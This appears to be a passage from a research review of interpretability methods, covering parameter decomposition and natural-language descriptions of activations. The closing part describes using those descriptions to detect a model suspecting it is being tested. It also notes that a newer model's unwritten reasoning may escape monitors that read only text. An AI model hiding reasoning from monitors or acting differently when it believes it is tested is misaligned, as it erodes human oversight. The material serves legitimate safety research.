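An SAE represents the activation at one layer but doesn't show how the network produced it. Transcoders approximate one step of that computation by predicting MLP outputs. A crosscoder is closer to an SAE, but each latent has a separate decoder direction for each of several layers, so one latent can represent a feature that builds up gradually. To explain a probe's score, a researcher would use the crosscoder's decoder directions for the probe's layer. Transcoders and crosscoders both leave some error, and error terms interrupted many of the paths in Anthropic's 2025 transcoder graphs.

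Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead. Braun and others introduced one version in early 2025, and Bushnaq and others followed with a more scalable one the same year. Neither had decomposed a full language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did so with a four-layer model of 67 million parameters, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding matrices. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

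W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures its input along one direction, v_c, and adds a multiple of another direction, u_c, to the output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. Training keeps the remainder Δ small, favors simple subcomponents, and encourages only a few of them to matter on any one token.

Under the strictest condition, a researcher must be able to remove the unimportant subcomponents in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Removing them all at once is a weaker test, because if two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, removing both may have no effect even though removing either one does. Deletion experiments on probes have the same problem, which is why Tiwari and colleagues changed fewer answers when they deleted their full set of shared latents.

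About 10,000 of the decomposition's subcomponents were ever important, and an average of 205 were important on each token. Running the model on only the important ones raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers counted. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8 to 12 percent of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used an optimizer to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so the condition fails under a thorough search. They don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but that leaves open how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

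Parameter decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, although transcoders overfitted more to their training objective. Subcomponents also split less than transcoder latents. As a further check, the researchers used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

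Each subcomponent of a matrix that writes to the residual stream would contribute (w·u_c)(v_c·x) to a probe's score, where x is the matrix's input. A researcher could then see which parts of the network produced the score. But the method judges importance by the effect on the model's output, and a probe can use information that the model ignores, so the researcher would have to include subcomponents that the method marked as unimportant.

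The method also needs better tests with known answers. In 2025, Braun and others built a toy network for testing parameter decomposition, but later work showed that it didn't compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modified that network and plan to test decomposition methods on their version.

### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of latents with a written description. One copy of the language model receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward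 descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, which raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can express ideas for which an SAE has no latent, but many of their details are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check in other ways.

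One such hypothesis concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

Editing a description also offers a new way to intervene on the model. When the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. A researcher could apply the same method to a probe by removing every mention of role-play from a description and taking the dot product of w with the difference between the two rebuilt activations.

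Contamination remains possible with descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions also miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance, so they can't show what else a probe might be using. The researchers present the method as a complement to existing tools and don't claim that its descriptions are complete.

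Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has since dropped this as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough to underlie monitors that Anthropic already runs, though not well enough to be the main line of defense.

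The change also reflects new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can test a hypothesis about one episode of misbehavior without decomposing everything the model represents.
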